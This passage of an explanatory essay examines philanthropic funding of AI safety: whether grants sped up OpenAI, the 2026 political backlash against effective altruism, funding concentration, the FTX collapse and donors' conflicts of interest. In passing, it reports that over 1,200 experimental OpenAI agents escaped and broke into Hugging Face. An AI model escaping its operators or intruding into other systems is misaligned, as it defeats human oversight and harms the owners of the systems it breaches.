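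### How much sooner?

To measure this kind of harm, a donor would need to know when the technology would have arrived without the money. Moskovitz has tried to answer this for the 2017 grant. OpenAI was already more than a year old, so he sees effectively no chance that it wouldn't have existed without the grant. He thinks it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so done its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier. Other donors might also have given more. He is sceptical that the grant sped up AI and hopes that it slowed AI's development.

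Moskovitz has an obvious reason to prefer this account, but it is plausible. He recalls that Altman invited Open Philanthropy to join without any sign of needing the money. His point that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the $1 billion its first donors had promised looks weak, because Musk, who had offered to cover any shortfall, gave $38 million in all. The grant was also large compared with OpenAI's plans for computing power. According to July 2017 emails that OpenAI published, it planned to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000. This would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for the next year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year could have paid for more than half of the total.

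How much a grant improves a laboratory's chance of success depends on how much other money the laboratory has. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract big investors. A $30 million grant pays for 30 experiments, which would raise the chance of at least one success from zero to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, for a laboratory with no other money. For a laboratory that already has $100 million, the grant would raise the chance from 63% to 73%. A laboratory with $1 billion in hand would almost certainly succeed without the grant. The 1% is an invented figure, and nobody at OpenAI could have known the true one in 2017.

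Even if a donor knew that a grant had brought one result forward by a year, the technology might not arrive a year earlier. If the next step depends on chips that nobody has made yet, most of the gain would disappear. The gain can also grow, as when ChatGPT's success prompted Google to hurry, and a small lead at one company led several to spend faster.

The most common defence in these cases is that somebody else would have done the same thing, and sometimes there is good evidence for it. Two laboratories made H5N1 spread between ferrets at about the same time, so stopping one would have delayed the result very little. But NIH supported both, and might have delayed both if it had refused to fund such work. Schulman, who would supposedly have developed something like human feedback without Christiano, also worked at OpenAI. That is a good defence of Christiano's choice of research topic, but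 a much weaker defence of a donor who was funding the whole laboratory.

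## How do funded advocacy campaigns provoke political backlash?

When donors pay to influence policy on a dangerous technology, opponents can attack the funding as well as the policy. In the United States, AI safety donors paid for congressional fellows, research and campaigns, and their opponents publicly criticized them for it. By September 2026, senior officials were treating fear of an AI catastrophe as a sign that someone belonged to the opposing political camp, even though most of the president's voters shared that fear to some degree.

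### From fellowships to a "hoax"

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The arrangement wasn't unusual, since Congress has few technical experts of its own and scientific societies have paid for fellows there since 1973. But critics said the fellows would distract lawmakers from AI's present harms, and they pointed to the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had already published its grants, but the article brought to Washington's attention that one billionaire's fortune paid for some of the people advising on AI.

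In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. One of its sponsors was the political arm of a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded, and opponents used this link to portray the bill as a project of the effective altruism movement. The governor vetoed it that September, though he gave other reasons.

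After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his advisers took up the criticism. That October, David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring officials into rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that his colleague Sriram Krishnan argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence. Krishnan called them an "AI safety industrial complex", and Sacks has used a similar phrase, "Doomer Industrial Complex". The criticism in 2023 had mostly been about who was paying the fellows, but Krishnan was also telling Republicans that the fellows' allies sided with their political opponents.

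The administration's hostility later softened. In June 2025, it removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, a government office that tests models. Less than a year later, a new model that could find weaknesses in widely used software alarmed officials, and they turned to the renamed office for reviews. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the change as going from sneering to something like mild panic.

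On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon's posts drew 173 million views. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for ways to slow development.

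The administration responded within a week. On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the ideology behind AI safety was dystopian. Scribner (2026) sets out the sequence in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Gold (2026) describes in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* how officials cast effective altruists as the enemy in a series of online jokes and images.

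A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. It said the effective altruism movement put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo also brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without directly tying them to Dario Amodei. These points suggest to conservative readers that people who worry about AI are on the left, but don't address whether AI is dangerous. The suggestion is easy to make because 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of effective altruists leaned left. Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement, and neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei identifies as an effective altruist, but the memo called their family's philanthropic connections "the Anthropic knot".

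### Both sides follow the money

Each side accuses the other of buying its support. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the *Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) makes this charge against the donors, alleging a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The *Review* is a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded.

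His account begins on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced a bill in the House of Representatives. Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's current campaign and the largest to Obernolte's. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

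Wang traces both nonprofits to effective altruism. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, gave money to a political action committee that Anthropic indirectly finances. Some of these links are weak. Bankman-Fried's businesses collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. Wang also connects Adler to the movement through the Roots of Progress Institute, but that institute exists to promote technological progress, so it is unlikely to support a slowdown.

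People from a small network with overlapping funders did help organise the letter, and readers could reasonably want to know that. But it doesn't mean that anyone planned the escape of OpenAI's agents, or that 1,300 employees signed something they didn't believe.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) makes the opposite accusation. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had been around for a while but spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups with ties to the AI industry.

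Johnston writes for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has often criticised OpenAI. He concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the case for AI risk, and that some of the most active critics had no known link to industry. His method can't establish how much of the criticism came from industry, because he searched for particular attacks and then looked at who was making them. The spike in posts is also weak evidence of coordination, since people who have never met will post about the same event on the same day, and Wang's case has the same flaw.

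The evidence of paid posts is stronger. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* followed tracking links in posts on X and found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote a series of mostly pro-industry articles. Only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI. At least two dozen campaigns about AI seem to have gone through one marketing company, Urban Legend, which declined to comment. Most of the posts didn't disclose any payment. One that did named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

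Encode, one of the nonprofits in Wang's investigation, had already been a target in April, when its general counsel received an email from a bot posing as a reporter called Michael Chen for an AI-written news site. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* links the site to a consulting firm at the centre of what it calls OpenAI's $125 million political operation.

That operation is the super PAC Leading the Future, whose main backers are Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. So much of what both sides describe as a story about philanthropy is a fight between companies. Philanthropic donors have less control over that fight than either Wang or the White House memo suggests, but the attacks on Anthropic still affect the donors' grantees.

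### Did the public turn against AI safety?

A campaign for AI safety would have backfired with the public if it had left people less worried or less willing to accept regulation. Polls from September 2026 do not show this. In a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) breaks the answers down by how people voted in 2024. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers an AP-NORC poll from later that month on the pace of AI development, with a comparison of the parties' supporters.

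| View, and dates of the poll | All adults | Democratic side | Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (13–15 September) | 63% | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| Development should pause (13–15 September) | 48% | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |
| AI is developing too fast (24–28 September) | 64% | About three-quarters of Democrats | About half of Republicans |

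Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cited Politico's 63% figure in suggesting that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the administration began its attacks. But Politico's pollsters conducted the survey on the days when the attacks began, so the figure can't measure a response to them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

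The table also doesn't show that the gap widened from ten points to about 25 in two weeks, because Trump voters aren't quite the same group as people who call themselves Republicans, and the polls asked different questions. A voter can, for example, think AI is very dangerous and still want America to build it before China does.

The gap could widen, though. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a welfare policy and told them which party supported it. The students mostly sided with their own party, whether the policy was generous or harsh, and believed they had judged it on its merits. If voters treat AI the same way, repeated attacks from a Republican president could turn many of his supporters against safety rules they now favour.

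That hadn't happened by the end of September. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better at handling it. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, a majority so large that it must include many Republicans.

The public shares much of the donors' concern, but the federal executive branch attacks their movement. The campaigns may have backfired with officials, whom donors had spent a decade trying to persuade, though officials may have had other reasons for their opposition.

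### Would the backlash have come without the donors?

Berger and Oehlsen attribute the well-financed opposition to AI's growing economic importance. They lead the biggest funder in the field, so they have reason to prefer that explanation to one that blames their grants. But it fits what officials say they want. The administration fears falling behind China, and Forlini adds that it worries a slowdown could bring down the stock market, which AI shares have pushed up. A safety movement would have raised both concerns even without philanthropic money.

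The timing is also evidence against the donors' importance. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's resignation with earlier ones. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres weren't yet a political issue, so he had only his argument. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, public opposition to data centres still barely existed. By September 2026, millions of people were angry about AI for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Donors had funded safety work throughout, so their money can't by itself explain why one resignation had a much greater effect than the others.

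OpenAI's runaway agents would also have made news without any donor's help, and the warnings that September came from the companies' own heads. No grant programme has affected public attention to AI as much as that month's news did. Johnston reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI gained more salience with the public in a single week that month than in the previous year.

The donors still made some difference. They paid for institutions that were ready to respond to events, so two nonprofits could help organise 1,300 employees within a week. They also gave opponents someone convenient to blame. Without a philanthropic movement, Sacks could still have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that suited it, but the network of foundations, institutes and congressional fellows he described would hardly have existed.

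Not all the critics are paid to object. Rao (2026), who has friends in the movement, argues in *EA Safety* that it has become powerful enough to be a problem itself. He thinks its members are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty but bad at questioning the assumptions behind those numbers, such as which futures matter and who gets to set priorities. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who calls the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous, though he has invested in an AI company. Rao objects to influence that donors did buy, so a funder can't answer him by showing that Andreessen Horowitz also spends money.

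Even without philanthropic money, there would probably have been a backlash once AI companies and the White House first saw a serious threat of regulation. It would have focused more on companies and China and less on a philosophy. The money probably made the attack more personal and helped opponents tie separate groups together. No one knows how much legislation was lost as a result.

### Radical groups and moderate ones

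Some AI safety groups want modest rules, such as a requirement to report dangerous incidents, while others want to halt the development of superintelligence. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. Radicals may make moderates look reasonable, or people may blame the moderates for what the radicals do.

The best experimental evidence suggests that a movement's radical groups can increase support for its moderate ones. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group in the same movement that used tactics such as destroying property. The moderate group looked less extreme by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't produce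 the effect.

A real protest had a similar but small effect. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policy didn't change, so a donor who cared only about policy would have seen no measurable gain.

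Violent protest can turn voters against a movement. The political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties near black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, and found that nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote nearby by 1.6% to 2.5%. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, perhaps enough to decide the election. That range is wide, and the estimate relies on rainfall, which keeps people off the streets. It assumes that rain in April 1968 affected the November vote only through the protests. But Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock, who studied 106 nonviolent campaigns against governments around the world, found that armed groups fighting for the same cause made no consistent difference to whether the campaigns succeeded.

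These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. People can view Friends of the Earth more favorably when they compare it with Just Stop Oil, and still vote for a candidate who promises order. Moderate groups also benefit only if people can tell the groups apart, which participants in an experiment can do because the researchers describe each group to them.

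On 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man attacked Sam Altman's home with a petrol bomb. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* reports that the suspect had written a manifesto about AI's threat to humanity, in which he advocated killing the heads of AI companies. Nolan (2026) noted that two protest groups, Pause AI and Stop AI, soon faced questions about the attack. Voters who hardly know these groups exist are unlikely to distinguish them from a think tank that tests models.

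Opponents have an incentive to blur the differences further, as the White House memo did by putting Amodei, Bankman-Fried and shrimp welfare in one document. The movement causes some of the blurring itself. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat and longtime member, argues in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that people judge effective altruism by a loud minority who put the chance of extinction above 50%. From many conversations, she suspects that more of them than it appears privately put the chance lower and express certainty to spur action. If she is right, they are risking other people's credibility as well as their own.

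### Working quietly or campaigning openly

Coefficient Giving tries to reduce the risk of backlash by keeping AI safety bipartisan. Berger and Oehlsen say it is a mistake to frame safety as a partisan issue, because everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe and American legislation usually needs votes from both parties.

Funders can find it hard to support advocacy across the political spectrum. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main backer, said some time ago that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser has said that his team regularly found other donors for such work, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic replied that the limits discourage conservatives from founding groups or applying for grants. Both can be true, since good proposals may be scarce partly because founders who expect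 a refusal don't apply.

Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a growing group of sceptics on the right who object to AI's effects on children, jobs and copyright, and some who object on theological grounds. A donor who wants support from both parties could fund people who already hold these views and let them make their own case, because hiring a few Republicans to deliver a message written in San Francisco would risk another exposé.

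Muehlhauser favors a lot of quiet work, a preference he set out before the 2026 backlash. He credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who spent years behind the scenes. His examples include government safety institutes, export controls on chips and AI companies' voluntary safety policies. He thinks public argument can achieve only so much while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused few deaths. But he also considers lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and he encourages people who expect disaster to say so loudly.

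Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement would politicise the debate and bring chaos to policymaking by trying to overturn the existing political situation. Quiet advocates can trade favours with both parties, which is difficult once supporters see every compromise as a betrayal.

When insiders win a policy quietly, though, the next government can reverse it with little protest. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI and that the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Few voters had asked for either measure, so few complained. But the US safety institute survived under a new name, and its staff had expertise that officials wanted once a model frightened them. A low-profile office may survive a hostile administration better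 than a well-known law.

Donors also can't keep AI policy out of public debate by declining to fund campaigns. Coxon didn't need a grant to reach 173 million views, and the industry's political groups will campaign whatever safety funders do. If those funders pay only for private briefings, voters will hear about AI policy mainly from people with shares in AI companies. A majority already supports safety standards, and that support matters more to lawmakers who know about it. This is a good argument for some public campaigning, particularly for specific measures.

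Advocacy groups should disclose their funders, because publicly listed donors are much harder to portray as a conspiracy, and hiding them gives critics a second scandal. Disclosure won't stop attacks, and it may even make opponents' research easier. Open Philanthropy had already published the grants that became a story in 2023, and Wang found Encode's funders on Encode's own website.

Disclosure matters most for paid videos and posts. AI safety groups have approached science educators with large followings, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Viewers trust these educators because they seem independent. Labeling a video as sponsored might lead a few viewers to ignore it, but an undisclosed payment that came out later could discredit both the educator and the cause. It would also leave safety groups unable to complain about the 80 influencers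 on the other side.

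## What goes wrong when a field depends on a few donors?

A few donors supply much of the money for AI safety, which is why opponents could trace so many groups back to them. This makes the groups easy to attack. Even without opponents, a grantee may keep quiet about its funder's mistakes, and an organisation that has done nothing wrong may close because its donor lost interest or went bankrupt.

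### How concentrated is the money?

Nobody keeps complete accounts of AI safety giving, so estimates of the largest funder's share depend heavily on what they include. Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money, but it gave no percentage. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building (paying for training, institutions and careers so that more people work on a problem) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

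| What the estimate covers | Total | Coefficient Giving's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philanthropic giving to AI safety and security, 2024 | $450–750 million | $168 million | 22–37% |
| Main specialist funders, 2025 | About $550 million | About $400 million | 72% |
| Main specialist funders, 2026 (expected) | About $1.8 billion | About $1 billion | 56% |
| A critic's tally, October 2026 | $2.9 billion | About $2.1 billion | 71% |

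The 2024 share is low partly because the total comes from Coefficient Giving's own rough comparison with climate giving, and partly because the $168 million seems to leave out its grants for AI policy. The figures for specialist funders are best guesses from public information, and they include some money twice when one funder gives through another. The critic's $2.9 billion combines past and projected giving, so Coefficient Giving's 71% is not its share of any one year's spending. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules, earlier counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors. Fortune (2025) names Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

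Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks. This figure covers only one funder's grants, so it doesn't show how much other donors give to work on these risks.

Coefficient Giving appears to supply more than half of the specialist money, and most of that comes from one couple through Good Ventures. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says that donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million, about a fifth, of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025.

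Individual organisations can depend on one funder far more than the field as a whole does. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant equals more than a quarter of what all the specialist funders gave in 2025. Few people make these decisions. To move faster, Coefficient Giving changed its process so that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

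### Grantees who can't afford to disagree

A donor can influence what a grantee thinks without giving instructions. The director of an institute with one main funder knows who will decide on its next grant and can guess which findings would make that discussion awkward.

In June 2017, Barry Lynn, who ran the programme on monopolies at New America, a Washington think tank, praised the European Union for fining Google €2.4 billion. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million. The New York Times reported that Schmidt expressed his displeasure and that New America's president soon told Lynn his team had to leave. The president said the problem was Lynn's behaviour towards colleagues, and Google denied any part in the decision. Even if both accounts were true, everyone else at New America had a new reason to be careful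 about criticising Google.

Evidence from AI safety is thinner. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) reports hearing that groups of friends started performing for regranters, who were given Bankman-Fried's money and chose the final recipients on his behalf. In 2024, Moskovitz accepted a critic's report that his funding decisions had produced a chilling effect, though he said he hadn't intended one. These accounts are second-hand, and grantees who have kept quiet to protect their grants are unlikely to say so publicly.

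Grantees might also agree with their funder for the innocent reason that funders pick people whose views they find convincing. Jacobin describes AI safety funding as spreading money around a self-selecting community. From outside, this selection looks the same as grantees changing their views to please a donor. The effect on the field is also similar, since few people have both the money and the inclination to argue.

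Some grantees do argue. Coefficient Giving paid for the two studies that reached opposite conclusions about AI and biological weapons. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has publicly criticised the funder for years and accused it in 2024 of making the field's funding too centralised. Open Philanthropy had declined to fund several of his projects. But in 2026, Moskovitz was among the first donors to Habryka's new grant programme, Lightcone Commons. Public criticism didn't end the relationship, although someone less well known might not want to take that risk.

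Even if grantees were completely frank, a dominant funder's errors would become the field's errors. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that advances in AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was still catching up in 2025. It was glad that a smaller, independent fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some of that research. Without that fund, good projects would have had to wait for Coefficient Giving to change its mind.

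### Does a big donor keep others away?

Donors who see that a billionaire already funds AI safety institutes may conclude that the field doesn't need their money. Economists call it crowding out when one source of funding reduces donations from others, and they have studied it mostly with government grants. In 2011, James Andreoni and Abigail Payne examined more than 8,000 American charities and estimated that each extra dollar from the government reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Almost all of the drop occurred because the charities did less fundraising, so donors hadn't necessarily decided that the charities had enough money. But Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith later studied British charities that had applied for lottery grants and found little sign of crowding out.

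If the American result applies to foundations, a fairly simple remedy is for grantees with one generous backer to keep asking others for money. Coefficient Giving's grantees have some reason to do so, because many of the leading ones want only a minority of their income to come from a single source. If a group sets the limit at half, each dollar from a new donor lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. But the limit can also hurt a group that can't find enough other donors. If it needs $10 million and raises only $3 million elsewhere, it can accept only $3 million from Good Ventures and must make do with $6 million, even though Good Ventures would gladly pay for the rest.

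A big donor can also put others off by making a field seem like its own property. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that effective altruism had become less appealing to other funders as his foundation expanded. He thought the two were related, and that having Good Ventures as the only large funder was hindering a more diverse group of funders. Habryka went further and said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building systems for other donors to give through, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money. Moskovitz was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for lost time. Another participant defended Open Philanthropy, saying that Tallinn could pay for these systems himself and that they would be less independent of Open Philanthropy if it paid for them.

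New donors have since arrived. In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and its expected share of specialist funding fell in 2026 even as its own grants more than doubled. So any crowding out was not permanent. But the OpenAI Foundation, which planned to start giving on a large scale that year, accounts for part of the change. Replacing some of the field's dependence on a Facebook fortune with dependence on OpenAI shares adds donors but creates a more serious conflict of interest.

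### When a donor leaves

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. They included work on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration and on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Moskovitz explained that each cause took up his attention and hurt his reputation, as well as costing him money. He worried, for example, that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

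This change was small for the donor, but a few percent of a very large budget can be most of the money in a very small field. Habryka and others objected that the unusual causes had attracted much of the movement's talent and several of its other donors. Moskovitz replied that he would still fund plenty of unusual work and hoped people who cared more about these causes would take the lead. Some did. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, now runs a fund for digital minds.

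The nuclear security field relied heavily on the MacArthur Foundation, which had been one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons for decades. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would stop funding this work. Its recent programme had focused on curbing the materials used in bombs, and outside evaluators saw no clear path to that goal. The foundation wound the programme down over about two years and made final grants to help organisations adjust. Russia invaded Ukraine during that period, so the foundation was withdrawing its money just as governments began talking about nuclear war again. Longview later opened a fund for nuclear weapons policy, but researchers who had taken jobs elsewhere in the meantime might not come back.

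MacArthur reasonably held that donors should stop paying for strategies that don't work. But a foundation that requires visible progress will tend to abandon nuclear security when treaties are collapsing and progress is hardest to see, which may be when the work matters most. A single large funder that applies this test can shrink the whole field at once, whereas several funders would probably reach different conclusions at different times.

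### The collapse of the Future Fund

Grantees of the FTX Future Fund got no notice before it collapsed. Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term future, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. It moved quickly, in part by giving more than 100 regrantors their own budgets.

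On 10 November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from his customers.

Some grantees had hired people or turned down other offers because they had been promised grants. Those who had already received money could lose it, because an American bankruptcy estate can recover certain payments, including gifts, made in the two years before the filing. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruism projects, agreed to return all $26.8 million that its British and American charities had received from FTX and its affiliates in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided without waiting for a court that its $1.25 million grant morally belonged to FTX's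 customers or creditors, and said it would return the money.

Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for help, but it also paused most of its new commitments to long-term causes while it worked out how much stricter it had to be. FTX's failure therefore made money scarcer even for groups that had never taken FTX money, and it left the field with one dominant donor again. Moskovitz later recalled that when FTX appeared, it felt as though plurality was finally happening, but most of the change was the addition of one donor.

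The damage to reputations spread further than the money had. Bankman-Fried had presented himself as the movement's model donor, and Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, writes that his fraud nearly discredited the movement. The effect among members was more modest. A survey by the research group Rethink Priorities found that their satisfaction with the community fell by roughly half a point on a ten-point scale. Outside the movement, the association with Bankman-Fried has lasted for years. The *Stanford Review*'s 2026 investigation mentioned Longview's old grant from his foundation. Jacobin's article includes a photograph of Caroline Ellison, a convicted executive from his companies, and notes that Manifund, a platform for AI safety grants, had hired her despite considerable uproar.

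Young thinks it is obvious in hindsight that Open Philanthropy should have paid somebody to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, however uncomfortable that would have been. Professional investors with far better access to FTX's accounts missed the fraud, so an investigator might have missed it too. But charities had information that the investors may have lacked. Time magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. An investigator could have found those colleagues, and a charity that had heard from them might at least have kept his money in reserve or avoided making him its public face.

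Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifund, thinks the larger mistakes around the Future Fund were things people failed to do, so he would not simply blame the speed of its grants. He also wonders about its decision to keep regrantors' names private. The fund wanted to stop people from flattering regrantors, but he suspects the secrecy didn't really work. Manifund publishes the names, so outsiders can look for favouritism, but applicants also know whom to flatter.

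### Who profits from the companies under review?

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and once a non-voting observer on its board. His stake was likely to be worth billions of dollars when the company went public. The New York Times article that Jacobine reposted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) describes him as worried that Anthropic, and AI in general, is advancing too fast for society to control. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety.

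Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021, and is also an observer on its board. He is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentator's newsletter, adds that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on how it calculates the ratings, and that SaferAI has published no policy on conflicts of interest. The newsletter accepts that three downgrades suggest the ratings aren't simply friendly, but it objects to the arrangement itself, which would have to be disclosed in medicine.

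Some evidence supports the comparison with medicine. A 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, found that studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than studies with other sponsors. The usual signs of poor method didn't explain the difference, so checking each study for obvious flaws would not have revealed it. But these companies were paying for studies of their own products. A philanthropist who holds shares in one AI company and funds a group that rates all AI companies has a weaker and less predictable influence.

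It isn't even clear which conclusion the bias would favor. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the grant behind Redwood at $36 million. A cynic could say that Moskovitz stood to gain from a harsh report, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic, or from a mild one, because a scandal might lead to rules that hurt every AI company. Nothing suggests that either interest affected Redwood's work, but Redwood can't refute the suspicion through its findings, since a cynic could explain any conclusion this way.

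Advocates face a similar charge. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that other people should take over the campaign. The *Stanford Review* makes nearly the opposite accusation, that the movement's donors engineered a campaign to slow AI down. Many of these donors' grantees call for a slowdown that could make the donors' shares worth less, which would be odd if those shares determined what grantees say. The influence may be subtler, so that a group demands rules for the whole industry but hesitates to say that Anthropic in particular should stop.

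Evaluators can refuse certain money. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This rule stops a company from buying a good report, but it doesn't cover a grant from somebody who owns part of the company. An evaluator that refused every donor with AI shares would now have few large donors left.

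Divestment removes a financial conflict of interest, but owners can have reasons to keep their shares. In 2024, Karnofsky had moved from Open Philanthropy to work on AI policy, and his wife was Anthropic's president. He said she had made a promise, which wasn't legally binding, to give away 80% of her equity. He also said she didn't plan to sell all of it, partly because the shares carried important voting rights. A safety-minded founder who sells may transfer those votes to an investor who cares less about safety. Karnofsky relied on disclosure instead, and often mentioned his marriage at the start of meetings. This let listeners discount what he said, but it didn't remove his financial incentive.

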